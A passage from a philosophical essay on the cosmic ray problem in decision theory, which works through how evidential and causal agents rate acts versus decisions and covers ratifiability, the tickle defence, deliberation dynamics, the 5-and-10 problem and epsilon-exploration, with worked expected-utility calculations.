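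But what an agent supposes to be different is a separate matter from how she works out the consequences. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a forum post that sorts decision theories by the questions they answer, notes that a causal theory has to specify whether it intervenes on the act, the decision, a disposition or an earlier choice of policy. An evidential theory has a similar choice of what to condition on. If EDT conditions on the decision, it keeps its distinctive verdicts in other cases. In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, an agent's decision to cooperate is evidence that her twin decides to cooperate, so she still cooperates where Carl defects. In the smoking lesion story, if the lesion makes people decide to smoke, the decision is as bad a sign as the smoking, and she may still refrain where Fiona smokes. The charge of borrowing is therefore fair about why someone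 might select D, but the resulting theory is neither CDT nor FDT.

Decisions are not entirely safe from interference either, and this objection is harder to answer. Schwarz imagines a demon who watches for signs that you are about to make a certain decision and prevents it. He also asks why a person could not be mistaken about what she has decided. A ray that struck a moment earlier and reversed the decision itself would have the same effect as the demon. If Eve then found that she had decided on the $100, that would be evidence of a strike, and the calculation for the act would apply to the decision too. She would have to treat something earlier still as her option, such as what she was inclined to decide. By Schwarz's account, Hedden accepts that an agent whom a demon would block lacks the ability to decide, and holds that decision theory doesn't apply to such cases. Schwarz thinks the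 proposal to treat options as decisions is on the right track but needs amending.

Jeffrey had another idea for options that an agent can't guarantee, which Schwarz describes as largely forgotten. Choosing, on this model, is like accepting a gamble: the option is an assignment of probabilities to several outcomes, and none of them has to be certain. Deciding on the $100 would then be an option that gives probability 1 − ε to taking the $100 and ε to taking the $1. Whether this rescues Eve depends on how finely she divides up the outcomes. Suppose that q is 0 and ε is 0.001, and that she assigns new probabilities only to the two acts, leaving her other beliefs about each act as they were. She still believes that any $100 comes from a ray, so the gamble on the $100 is worth

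0.999 × (−900) + 0.001 × 1 ≈ −$899.10

while the gamble on the $1 is worth about $0.10. She takes the $1. If she instead assigns 0.999 to "I take the $100 and no ray strikes" and 0.001 to "I take the $1 and a ray strikes", the gamble is worth $98.90 and she goes for the $100. Schwarz's main complaint about Jeffrey's model is that it has no rule for turning the acts an agent can perform into assignments of this kind. In Eve's case, that missing rule would decide between a gain of $98.90 and a loss of $899.10.

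## How the ray strikes and how the agent finds out

Taking the $100 is the better decision if rays reverse both decisions equally often and every strike costs the agent the same amount. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't say that the rates are equal, and in their problem the agent pays only if she learns of the strike.

### Rays that strike one decision more than the other

Let a be the probability that a ray reverses a decision for $100, and b the probability that it reverses a decision for $1. The payoffs stay the same, so

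EU(D = $100) = 100(1 − a) − 999a = 100 − 1,099a

EU(D = $1) = (1 − b) − 900b = 1 − 901b

and deciding on the $100 is better by

99 − 1,099a + 901b

If rays strike only people who decide on the $100 (b = 0), the $1 is the better decision once a exceeds 99/1,099, or about 9%. If rays strike only people who decide on the $1, the $100 is always better, by at least $99. When strikes are as rare as in the original, the imbalance hardly matters. With a at one in a thousand and b at zero, the $100 is still better by $97.90.

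The effect on Eve is quite different if she conditions on her act. The $100 looks bad to her because a ray may have reversed a decision for $1, and the chance of that depends mainly on b:

P(R = 1 | A = $100) = (1 − q)b / [(1 − q)b + q(1 − a)]

With b = 0 this is zero for any q above zero. No ray ever makes her take the $100, so she takes it even when she shouldn't. If a is 20%, deciding on the $100 earns her −$119.80 on average, compared with $1 for deciding on the $1. With a = 0 and b = 0.001, by contrast, she falls into the trap much as before. Only strikes of this kind, in which a ray makes an agent take the $100 when she would have taken the $1, appear in the defence of EDT that prompted the dilemma. Strikes that turn a decision for the $100 into taking the $1 contribute almost nothing to Eve's mistake.

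The reason the rates differ also matters. If the $100 lies beside a window and deciding on it exposes the agent to more rays, Carl and Eve get the same figures when they both rate the decision. But suppose that whatever makes people live in the mountains, where there are more rays, also makes them decide on the $100. Carl's intervention on D doesn't change his altitude, so he uses the overall strike rate, qa + (1 − q)b, for both options and decides on the $100 if that rate is below one half. With a at 20% and b at zero, Eve decides on the $1 unless she already knows her altitude. This is the smoking lesion problem with altitude in place of the lesion, and rating the decision doesn't correct her choice here.

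### When the bill can be left out

In *Decisions are not about changing the world*, shminux left the $1,000 out of the calculation. In December 2019, Chris Leong, another writer on the same forum, thought the reasoning was correct but asked shminux to justify it. shminux answered that a strike is equally likely whichever sum the agent tries to take, so the $1,000 doesn't affect the decision. Leong then asked what general rule allowed shminux to remove the $1,000, and objected that doing so removes what makes the problem challenging. shminux replied by asking what the sentence about the ray means in observable terms, that is, what the agent intends and what actually happens.

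A cost can be left out if its expected size is the same given each option, because subtracting the same amount from both totals doesn't change their order. With a fixed bill, this requires P(R = 1) to be the same given each option. If rays strike evenly, that holds when the options are decisions, but when the options are acts it holds only at q = 0.5. Leong was therefore right that dropping the bill needs an argument. We can drop it only after settling what the options are and how the ray works, which is what shminux asked about.

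Leong also proposed a test case in which the hospital charges $999 "if you chose $1" and $1,000 otherwise. The rule no longer applies, so we have to keep the bill. But "chose" could refer to the act or to the decision.

If it refers to the act, the discount goes to an agent who ends up with $1. When a ray has struck, that is someone who decided on $100. The margin for deciding on the $100 is

(100 − 1,098ε) − (1 − 901ε) = 99 − 197ε

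If it refers to the decision, the discount goes to someone who decided on $1, and the margin is

(100 − 1,099ε) − (1 − 900ε) = 99 − 199ε

The original margin, 99 − 198ε, lies between the margins under the two readings. At ε = 0.001 those margins differ by a fifth of a cent, but the discount favours a different decision under each reading. A larger price difference could make the choice depend on the reading. If the hospital charges more to people who decided on the $100, the $1 becomes the better decision once the surcharge exceeds about $98,800 at ε = 0.001, or about $99 million when ε is one in a million. If it charges more to people who are holding the $100, no surcharge can make the $1 the better decision, because the people who pay it decided on the $1.

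shminux mentioned another uneven bill in the exchange: perhaps people who meant to take $1 and find themselves with $100 don't bother with the check-up. Deciding on the $1 is then worth 1 + 99ε, and it beats deciding on the $100 if ε is above about 8.3%. For Eve, taking the $100 never leads to a bill, so she takes it even if she is certain that a ray is responsible.

### Whether she notices

The default assumption that she always notices a strike is generous. Let λ be the probability that she notices one. Her expected bill after a strike is then λK instead of K. If she rates her decision and λ is the same for both kinds of strike, the bill still cancels. If she conditions on her act and is certain that she will decide on $1, she compares

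EU(A = $100) = 100 − 1,000λ

EU(A = $1) = 1

and takes the $100 whenever λ is below 0.099. She is still sure that a ray would be behind it, but she doubts that she would ever find out. For other values of q, the switching point falls from about 9.1ε to about ε(1,000λ − 99)/99.

Psychologists have measured something close to λ. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants caught 13% of the swaps at the time, or at most 26% counting those who mentioned a swap in an interview afterwards. Many gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that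 only the rejected face had. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports a similar result, with participants detecting at most 37.2% of the manipulated trials.

At a λ of 13%, Eve's expected bill after a strike would be $130. If she were certain of deciding on $1, she would value the $100 at −$30 and still refuse it, but the switching point would drop to about 0.3ε. These detection rates are probably too low for someone holding a banknote. Johansson and colleagues remark that people who reach for a beer very seldom end up with a glass of milk. On the other hand, if Eve finds $100 in her hand, she can easily explain why she might have chosen it, and may not look for another explanation.

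### How she could find out

If the agent learns of a strike by comparing the amount she is holding with the amount she remembers deciding to take, she must know her decision independently of her act. That makes it harder to see why she should consider only the act when she rates her options.

She could also learn of the ray from an alarm. If the alarm sounded after she had taken the money, λ would depend on how reliable it was. But a perfect alarm that sounded before she chose would remove the trap for any q above zero. If it stayed silent, she would know that no ray was coming, and taking the $100 would be worth $100. At q = 0 she couldn't assess taking the $100 at all, because she would take it only if a ray struck, and she would know that none was coming.

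Without memory or an alarm, the agent has to infer the strike from her own act. Eve, with q = 0, believes that only a ray could make her take the $100, so if she takes it, she concludes that a ray hit her. An agent with q = ε would think a strike only 50% likely. Suppose the agent goes to the hospital only if she is at least 95% sure that a ray hit her. Taking the $100 makes her that sure only if q is below about ε/19. If q is higher, she expects no hospital bill and takes the $100. If ε is one in a million, she turns down the $100 only if she gives herself less than about one chance in 19 million of deciding to take it.

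This way of finding out creates a problem for Carl too. Suppose he remembers nothing of his decision and is certain beforehand that he will decide on $1. If he intervenes to set his act to $100, he will see the $100, conclude that a ray has struck and pay for a check-up, whether or not there was a ray. His act then causes the bill through his belief, so the $100 is worth −$900 to him and he takes the $1. The original wording excludes this, because nobody can learn of a strike that didn't happen. A version in which the agent pays if she *believes* a ray has struck her would lead CDT to take the $1 too.

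### A ray that hits the hand and a ray that hits the reasoning

So far the ray has come between the agent's decision and her act, as if it had struck a nerve in her arm. But in the defence that Yudkowsky and Soares were answering, the ray strikes "her brain at a key moment". The reset in Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version also makes more sense if the ray damages the agent's reasoning.

To separate the two cases we need another variable, C, for the conclusion the agent is aware of reaching. D is still what her reasoning settles on before any ray interferes. If the ray hits her hand, C equals D but A differs from both. If it hits her reasoning, it reverses the decision before she is aware of it, so C differs from D, and her hand carries out C. In that case, her reasoning might settle on the $1, but after the ray strikes she is convinced that she should take the $100.

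Her conclusion is then evidence of a strike, just as her act is, and the same formula applies to both. With ε and q both at 0.001, an evidential agent gets these values for the $100 and the $1:

| What she conditions on | Ray hits the hand | Ray hits the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The act, A | −400.00 and 1.00 | −400.00 and 1.00 |
| The conclusion she is aware of, C | 98.90 and 0.10 | −400.00 and 1.00 |
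| The uncorrupted output, D | 98.90 and 0.10 | 98.90 and 0.10 |

Telling Eve to rate her decision is therefore ambiguous. If "decision" means the conclusion she is aware of reaching, the advice works only when the ray hits her hand. Of the three possible meanings, only the output of her uncorrupted reasoning avoids the trap in both cases.

She can't check whether the conclusion forming in her mind is that output, but she can still work out which output would be better. With probability 1 − ε, her reasoning controls what she takes, and an output of $100 earns her $99 more than an output of $1. With probability ε, a ray reverses her choice, and the $100 output earns her $99 less. The $100 output is therefore better on average by 99 − 198ε, the same margin as before. Yudkowsky and Soares have Fiona reason in a similar way about the smoking lesion. She doesn't know which of two procedures controls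 her action, so she multiplies the benefit of smoking by the probability that it is the one she is evaluating. They also allow for the possibility that behaviour doesn't match output in Newcomb's problem, where if her procedure outputs one-boxing, her body "almost surely" takes one box.

Where the ray lands also affects whether she notices it. After a strike on her hand, she remembers deciding on one sum and sees the other. After a strike on her reasoning, her memory matches the money, so λ could be close to zero. If λ is below 0.099, the trap disappears again, even for an agent who conditions on C and is certain that her reasoning will settle on $1. A strike on her reasoning can trap her only if something other than a mismatch reveals it, such as a scan or her surprise at her conclusion.

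Experiments can partly answer whether a person could sense such a strike directly. *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors* describes patients who felt a will to move, but did not move, when surgeons stimulated the parietal lobe of the brain. With stronger stimulation, they claimed to have made movements they had not made. *Free will debates* points out that the researchers did not test whether patients can tell an intention produced by stimulation from one of their own. Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, holds that intentions generally come before decisions and may be unconscious. If so, a ray could act before the agent is aware of any decision, too early for introspection to detect.

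In the causal graph, Carl is safe wherever the ray lands, because intervening on A, C or D leaves the probability of a strike at ε. But the graph doesn't explain how he would come to take the $100 if he had every reason to take the $1. *Why would you do that?*, a blog post by a defender of CDT, presents this as a dilemma for the theory. Suppose someone afraid of heights stays away from a cliff edge. If we imagine her walking towards it because she has lost her fear, we credit her with control over her feelings that she doesn't have. If a glitch in her brain makes her do it instead, she would turn back, "puzzled and disturbed, and seek medical advice".

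The second possibility closely resembles the cosmic ray problem. If Carl expects to take the $1, and the nearest situation in which he takes the $100 is one in which a ray has struck, then he too should count the check-up against the $100. A commenter on the post suggested excluding such situations by holding certain background facts fixed, including that people act for reasons that continue to motivate them. The post's author doubted that this would help someone with no reason to approach the cliff, since she would surely notice that she was making a bizarre mistake. Carl's case is easier because the extra $99 gives him an ordinary reason to take the $100.

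## What the agent believes about her own choice

If Eve evaluates the physical act of taking each sum, her choice depends on q, the probability she assigns beforehand to deciding on the $100. She takes the $1 if q is below the switching point q*, which is about nine times the chance of a cosmic ray strike. Yudkowsky and Soares give her a q this low without explaining why she has it, and an agent who prefers $100 to $1 seems to have little reason to hold that belief.

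### Where the belief could come from

She might estimate q from what other people have done, using Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened. If she has observed n people and all of them decided on the $1, the rule gives the next person a probability of 1/(n + 2) of deciding on the $100. If ε is 0.001, she has to observe about 110 people before q drops below q*. If ε is one in a million, she has to observe about 110,000.

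People who want money would rarely produce such a record. They might if someone nearby were buying $1 bills for $1,000, but then their choices would be little evidence about an agent who has no such buyer. They might also do so if they were all EDT agents who were already sure they would decide on the $1. Eve's belief would then be well founded, but we would still have to explain how those agents came to hold theirs.

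Her own record is an even less likely source. Before the first round, Laplace's rule gives q = 1/2, and EDT recommends the $100. She takes it, and her record becomes evidence that she will take the $100 again. To build up a record of $1 decisions, she would have to decide on the $1 repeatedly while EDT recommended the $100. If ε is one in a million and she plays one round a day, this would take about 300 years. She could have built the record under another rule and only recently adopted EDT, but the change of rule would be a reason to distrust the record.

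A forecast would work faster. Suppose she thinks the two decisions are equally likely, and a forecaster who is right 99% of the time tells her that she will decide on the $1. Her q falls to 0.01. If ε is 0.001, that is still just above q*, so she takes the $100 and the forecast is wrong. If the forecaster is right 99.9% of the time, q falls to 0.001, so she decides on the $1 and the forecast is right.

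Finally, she might work out q from how she reasons. She knows that she follows EDT and rates the act, so she can look for a value of q that her own choice would confirm. Both 0 and 1 qualify, because being certain of either decision would lead her to make it. She therefore can't determine q from her theory alone. Her preference for more money gives her some reason to expect to choose the $100, unless she already suspects that she expects to choose the $1, so a q near zero is plausible mainly for an agent who already has it.

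### Whether she should have a probability at all

Some philosophers hold that an agent who is still deliberating should not assign any probability to her options. Wolfgang Spohn argued for this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi summed it up as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that if probabilities are to guide choices, an agent should not assign them to the options she is choosing between. Suppose she prefers the $100 to the $1, and we offer her a ticket that pays $10 if she decides on the $100. She can buy the ticket and then decide on the $100, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $10. Someone who will pay $10 for a chance of $10 is normally certain of winning. But if the agent is certain that she will decide on the $100, then deciding on the $1 is no longer possible for her, and she has nothing left to choose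 between.

The same ticket shows why bets can't reveal Eve's q. If she prefers the $1, she will pay the full price for a ticket on the $1. We can infer from the price which option she prefers, but she would look certain to choose whichever one that was.

Rabinowicz examines these arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, and Levi's paper is a reply. Rabinowicz objects that an agent who doubts whether she will perform the act may be wary of betting on it. Levi answers that buying the ticket and performing the act together make up a single option, and that an agent must be sure of carrying out whatever she counts as an option. The cosmic ray problem separates deciding on an act from performing it. For an agent who means to decide on the $100, a ticket that pays if she *decides* on it is worth $10, while a ticket that pays only if she *takes* it is worth $9.99 at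 ε = 0.001. The one-cent difference comes from the probability she gives to a ray interfering, and neither price depends on how likely she thinks she is to decide on the $100.

If Levi is right, Eve can't use the premise of her argument, that she almost always takes the $1, because it is a probability for her own present choice. Without q she can't work out the chance of a strike given the act, so she can't use EDT to compare the acts. She can still rate her decisions, because that calculation never used q. Levi accepts theories that rate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option, and holds that they need no probability for the option itself. Even for the agent who was certain of deciding on the $1, the calculation no longer divides by zero if we treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. The decision also meets Levi's condition on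 options, but the act doesn't, because a ray may prevent Eve from carrying it out.

Rabinowicz distinguishes Levi's thesis from a weaker one, which forbids an agent only from assigning probability 0 or 1 to her own options. The weaker thesis rules out an Eve who is certain she will choose the $1. It doesn't help an agent who gives herself a one-in-a-million chance of deciding on the $100 when ε is also one in a million.

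The philosopher James Joyce rejects the thesis in both forms, as Liu and Price (2019) explain in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Joyce agrees that bets can't measure an agent's probabilities for her own acts, but he takes this to show only that such probabilities are hard to measure. He thinks an agent needs them to understand her acts as results of her decisions. But he holds that they must not affect how she rates the acts, because "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. Eve breaks this rule because her figure for taking the $100 depends on q, while Carl follows it because his calculation doesn't use q.

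In 2007 Joyce added the evidential autonomy thesis, which says that an agent who is deliberating, and regards herself as free, need not match her beliefs about her own acts to the evidence she had beforehand. These beliefs tend to make themselves true, so she will have evidence for whichever one she adopts. Eve may therefore disregard 110,000 decisions for the $1 and become confident that she will decide on the $100. If she does, EDT recommends the $100 and she turns out to be right. But she may also remain confident that she will decide on the $1, and she will be right about that too, so the thesis gives her no reason to change her belief.

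Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words, because Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief and Levi does not. They also think that Joyce's thesis is too weak, and that a deliberating agent *cannot* treat her past behaviour as evidence of what she will do, because she settles what she will do by asking what is worth doing. They contrast her with a digital assistant that predicts its owner's choices from her purchases and restaurant bookings. The assistant can assign a probability to the owner's next choice even though the owner has none. Eve is like an owner who checks the assistant's forecast while she is still deciding and uses it in her calculation.

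Liu and Price list Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, among those who find the case against such probabilities weak or mistaken. In *Evidential Decision Theory*, Ahmed describes decision-making as no less open to outside influence than digestion. If he is right, it is hard to see why an agent's long record of choices should stop being evidence as soon as she starts to deliberate. An evidentialist who accepts this keeps q in the problem and has to avoid the trap in some other way, such as by rating the decision.

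*Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), by Alan Hájek, rebuts many of the arguments for the thesis and suggests uses for these probabilities. The dilemma offers another use, since an agent who finds $100 in her hand and can't remember what she decided needs q to judge whether to go to the hospital. Levi could accept this, because the agent has stopped deliberating by then.

### Self-knowledge and the tickle defence

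Other defenders of EDT let the agent have beliefs about herself and argue that misleading correlations disappear if she knows herself well enough. Ellery Eells developed the best-known version, the tickle defence, for cases like the smoking lesion.

The name comes from an example that Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger if the predictor has put the million in the opaque box, and otherwise you don't. Once you have checked for the tickle, your choice of boxes tells you nothing more about the money. Eells argued that a rational agent always has something that does the same job, namely knowledge of her own beliefs and desires. A hidden cause such as the lesion can influence a rational choice only through these. If T is a full description of them, A the act and S the state of the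 world that she cares about, then

P(S | A and T) = P(S | T)

and EDT gives the same advice as CDT.

A cosmic ray strikes after Eve's beliefs and desires have settled what she decides, so it doesn't act through them. If she knows that she is deciding on the $1, then taking the $1 proves that no ray has struck, and taking the $100 proves that one has. Her self-knowledge therefore strengthens the correlation between her choice and the ray, which it was supposed to remove. The correlation is absent at q = 0.5, where she has no idea what she will decide, and perfect at q = 0.

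The defence would work against a ray that changed her desires. If a strike made her want the $1 more than the $100, she could notice the odd desire before she acted, and her act would then give her no further evidence about whether a ray had struck her.

*Metatickles and Ratificationism* objects to Eells on different grounds. It argues that even if deliberation made acts and states independent, it would guarantee the right act only where that act is dominant, meaning better in every state. That objection doesn't apply here, because taking the $100 is better with or without a strike. EDT would therefore recommend the $100 if self-knowledge made the act independent of the ray. Eells's defence fails because self-knowledge doesn't make them independent.

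Yudkowsky and Soares write that the tickle defence doesn't save EDT from such dilemmas, but they argue the point in detail only for a blackmail problem. In that problem Eve receives a truthful letter from which she can infer that her house is free of termites if she pays and infested if she refuses. She pays even if she knows for certain that she will. In the cosmic ray problem, perfect self-knowledge leads her to choose badly only if she knows that she is deciding on the $1.

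### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey later proposed that an agent test an option by supposing that she has finally decided on it. The decision is ratifiable if performing that option would then look at least as good as performing any alternative. The test assumes that she might slip and perform something other than what she decided on. Otherwise the alternatives would have probability zero given her decision, and she could not compare them with the option she chose.

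Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the prediction tracks the agent's decision and isn't affected by a slip in carrying it out. If she has decided to take one box, the million is 99% likely to be there whichever she then takes. Taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so the decision to take one box is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, the figures are $10,000 for one and $11,000 for both, so that decision is ratifiable. With the ratifiability test, EDT therefore agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes.

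In the cosmic ray problem every slip is a strike, and every strike costs $1,000:

| Final decision | Value of taking $100 | Value of taking $1 | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | −999 | Yes |
| $1 | −900 | 1 | Yes |

Both decisions pass, so the test can't choose between them.

Deciding on the $1 is ratifiable only if the check-up costs at least $99. Requiring ratifiability therefore rules out the $1 only when the check-up costs less than that, and in those cases EDT already gives the right answer, which is for Eve to take the $100.

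She could add a second step and pick the ratifiable decision with the higher expected utility, which is to take the $100. But then she is rating her decisions by expected utility, and the ratifiability test hasn't helped her choose.

Ratifiability is also doubtful as a general requirement, because an agent can be content with a decision once she has made it even though a much better one was available. The blog post *Back to ratificationism?* describes a type of case, due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which an agent may open one of two boxes or neither. Opening a box guarantees her at least a dollar, and opening neither earns her one cent. Because of how a predictor has filled the boxes, opening neither is the only ratifiable option, but it is clearly not the only rational one.

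### Deliberation as gradual change

So far q has stayed fixed while the agent calculates. Skyrms proposed treating deliberation as a process that changes q. The agent starts with some probability of choosing each option, compares their expected utilities, and becomes a little more confident that she will choose the one that looks better. Her new probabilities may change what her acts indicate about the world, so she compares the options again. Joyce similarly describes deliberation as growing confidence in whichever decision looks more attractive.

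A simple version of the rule is enough for Eve. At each step she moves q a tenth of the way towards 1 if taking the $100 looks better, and a tenth of the way towards 0 if taking the $1 looks better. Let ε be 0.001, which makes q* about 0.009.

- Starting from q = 0.5, the two acts are worth $99 and $0. She moves to 0.55, then to 0.595, and after 38 steps she is more than 99% sure of deciding on the $100.
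- Starting from q = 0.01, taking the $100 is worth only $9.84, but that still beats $0.99. She moves to 0.109 and then to about 0.198, and she also ends at the $100.
- Starting from q = 0.005, taking the $100 is worth about −$66. She moves to 0.0045, where it is worth about −$81, and then to 0.00405, where it is worth about −$98. She ends at the $1.

The process can settle at 0, at 1 or at q*, where the two acts look equally good. The point q* is unstable because even the slightest change in either direction grows.

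An agent who begins undecided therefore never ends up taking the $1, however much the hospital charges, because at q = 0.5 her act gives no evidence about cosmic rays. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the possible starting values of q lead to the $1 when ε is 0.001, and about 1 in 110,000 do when ε is one in a million. But she doesn't draw her starting value at random, and if it is below q*, longer deliberation of this kind only makes her more certain of choosing the $1.

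If she compares decisions instead of acts, the direction in which q moves no longer depends on its starting value. The $100 looks better to her at every q above zero, so q rises to 1.

Skyrms used the model to test whether Eells's defence works in Newcomb's problem. He assumed that the correlation between act and prediction fades as the agent becomes sure of her choice, and found that she can get stuck just short of certainty that she will take one box. Huttegger replies that the correlation should fade as she learns about her own mind, whether or not she is close to a choice. In this version, the probabilities of the million given one box and given two boxes move closer together throughout deliberation. Once they are close enough, taking both boxes looks better, and the agent ends up certain that she will do so.

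Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, shows that this result doesn't extend to every problem. In Khan's example, Death reliably predicts which of two cities a woman will be in. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing to the other city lowers her payoff by 1. On what Khan considers a plausible version of Huttegger's model, she becomes certain that she will flee if she starts from some points, and certain that she will stay if she starts from others. This happens because, in this problem, the boundary where the two options look equally good cuts across the states in which act and prediction are independent, so an agent who reaches independence may be on either side of it.

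In the cosmic ray problem, let x be the chance of a strike if Eve takes the $100 and y the chance if she takes the $1. The two acts are equally good when x − y = 0.099, and the $100 is better whenever the difference is smaller. The $100 is therefore better whenever act and strike are independent, since x then equals y. If deliberation made x and y converge, Eve would end up taking the $100 whatever their starting values.

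But her other beliefs don't let her bring x and y together. Since strikes are independent of her decision, ε and q determine both x and y, which are equal only at q = 0.5 and move apart as she grows more confident of either decision. Huttegger's model is meant only for agents who believe that nothing but their beliefs, desires and decision rule determines what they do. Eve has to doubt this, because a ray may reverse her choice, and Huttegger expects EDT and CDT to conflict only where an agent has such doubts.

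*Egan and Agents* suggests a revision of EDT that makes the two probabilities equal by stipulation. The agent takes a feature of the world that her choice can't affect and checks whether EDT would still recommend the same choice if she held that feature fixed. If Eve holds the ray fixed, the $100 is better whether or not it strikes, so her preference for the $1 fails the check. She then replaces x and y with any single made-up value and takes the $100. This works even at q = 0, but she overrides her actual probabilities on the grounds that her choice can't cause or prevent a strike.

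## When an option has almost no chance of being taken

Without the cosmic ray, if Eve is certain that she will take the $1, taking the $100 has probability zero. The conditional probabilities that EDT needs to rate the $100 are then undefined, so Eve cannot compare it with the $1. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents who are part of the world they reason about, calls this a divide-by-zero error.

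Even an ordinary agent can be certain that it won't take an option. Soares and Fallenstein point out that in a deterministic world, an accurate enough description gives probability zero to every action the agent won't take. Standard Bayesian models also give probability 1 to every logical truth, so an agent in such a model knows what it will do if it knows its own program. The question still matters to people who design agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes learning agents that predict their own actions along with everything else and choose in accordance with EDT. Such an agent could become certain of its next action.

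In *EDT vs CDT 2* (2018), Christiano calls the problem an important argument for CDT. A CDT agent evaluates an act by intervening to set it, so she always gets a value for it. Jessica Taylor agreed, but added that CDT has a drawback: if the agent is deterministic, she evaluates a situation in which a physical law is broken, and that could have other consequences. Taylor proposes a repair for EDT in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018).

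### The 5-and-10 problem

The problem in Taylor's title is the standard example of this difficulty. An agent that cares only about money chooses between $5 and $10. If it is certain that it will take the $5, its value for the $10 is undefined, and its program may assign it any number. If that number is below 5, the agent takes the $5, as it predicted.

An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can make the same mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. A proof of "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing" would therefore make it take the $5.

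1. Suppose that this statement has a proof. The agent will find it, given enough time, and take the $5.
2. The first half of the statement is then true, because the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true too. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
4. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
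5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, anyone who can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true can prove the statement itself.

So the proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough always finds it and takes the $5. Thinking for longer only makes this more likely. Demski and Garrabrant call proofs like this spurious.

A false condition can also make an option look too good. The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives a version in which an algorithm knows that it will never choose the $5. It deduces that choosing the $5 would bring any sum, however large, so it chooses the $5.

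Bad estimates can also survive in agents that learn from experience. Garrabrant gives an example in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved statements. It works like a market in which traders bet on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that taking the $10 will turn out badly, with the bet void if the agent doesn't take it. The bet pushes the agent's estimate for the $10 below its estimate for the $5, so the agent takes the $5. The trader then gets the stake back, and the same thing happens in the next round.

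A commenter suggested adding traders who would keep the probability of each action above some minimum. Another replied that this wouldn't be enough, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes *takes* the $10, however likely the agent thinks that is.

### Adding a small chance

The usual fix is to give every option some probability. Yudkowsky and Soares devised the cosmic ray problem to answer this defence. If Eve is certain she will take the $1 unless a ray interferes, the possibility of a ray lets her calculate a value for taking the $100, but that value is an average over only the cases in which she malfunctions.

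Demski and Garrabrant make the same objection with an agent that almost always takes the left of two paths. The agent reasons that a cosmic ray could damage its circuits and send it right, but that it would then be insane, which would have other bad consequences. They think an agent that always goes left for this reason is making a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein say the error comes from relying on correlations about what could in fact cause the agent to take an action, which are irrelevant to what would happen if it took that action.

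In one respect, Eve is worse off than the agent in Garrabrant's market. Suppose a trader bets that Eve will lose $900 overall if she takes the $100, and the bet is void if she takes the $1. In the 5-and-10 problem, such a bet survives because nobody tests it. In Eve's case, if ε is 0.001, cosmic rays make her take the $100 in about one round in 1,000, and the trader wins the bet each time.

Some philosophers would avoid the division by treating conditional probability as basic. In a comment on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a later post by Taylor, Abram Demski suggested that an agent much like an EDT agent could escape the 5-and-10 problem this way. Without a ray, Eve could then hold that taking the $100 would get her $100, even though she is sure she won't take it. But with a ray, taking the $100 has a positive probability, and the usual theories of basic conditional probability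 then require the same ratio as before, which gives −$900.

In the post, Taylor suggests that an agent who imagines acting differently should imagine having a different program. Eve would then imagine that she was built to take the $100, with no ray involved, and she would value the $100 at $100. Demski objected that the most likely world in which the agent had such a program might be very different from the real one, and that world's apparent value would have little to do with the choice. The cosmic ray problem illustrates the same danger, because the most likely cause of an unlikely act can have consequences of its own.

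### Forced exploration

Another way to give an option some probability is epsilon-exploration, which Demski and Garrabrant describe. The agent takes each action at random with some small probability. This works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. They suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. Exploration also defeats the rich trader, because its bets on the $10 are now sometimes settled, and Garrabrant's agent comes to take the $10 in all but a small fraction of rounds.

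To see what exploration does for Eve, suppose her reasoning always favours the $1, but with probability δ a random device makes her decide on the $100 instead. A ray can still reverse either decision, and the hospital charges only for rays. She estimates the value of the $100 by averaging over all the rounds in which she took it. With ε at 0.001, she can expect the following over a million rounds:

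| Exploration rate δ | Times she takes $100 by exploring | Times she takes $100 because of a ray | Average value of $100 | EDT's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 999 | 999 | −400 | $1 |
| 0.005 | 4,995 | 995 | −66 | $1 |
| 0.01 | 9,990 | 990 | 9.84 | $100 |
| 0.02 | 19,980 | 980 | 53.24 | $100 |

When she takes the $100 by exploring, she gets $99 more than she would have from the $1, but when a ray makes her take it, she ends up with $901 less. It takes 901/99, or about 9.1, exploratory rounds to make up for one strike. This is the same switching point as before, with δ in place of q, because deciding at random to take the $100 is still deciding to take it.

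Once she switches to the $100, her ordinary decisions to take it soon outnumber the cosmic ray strikes, and she no longer needs to explore to keep taking it.

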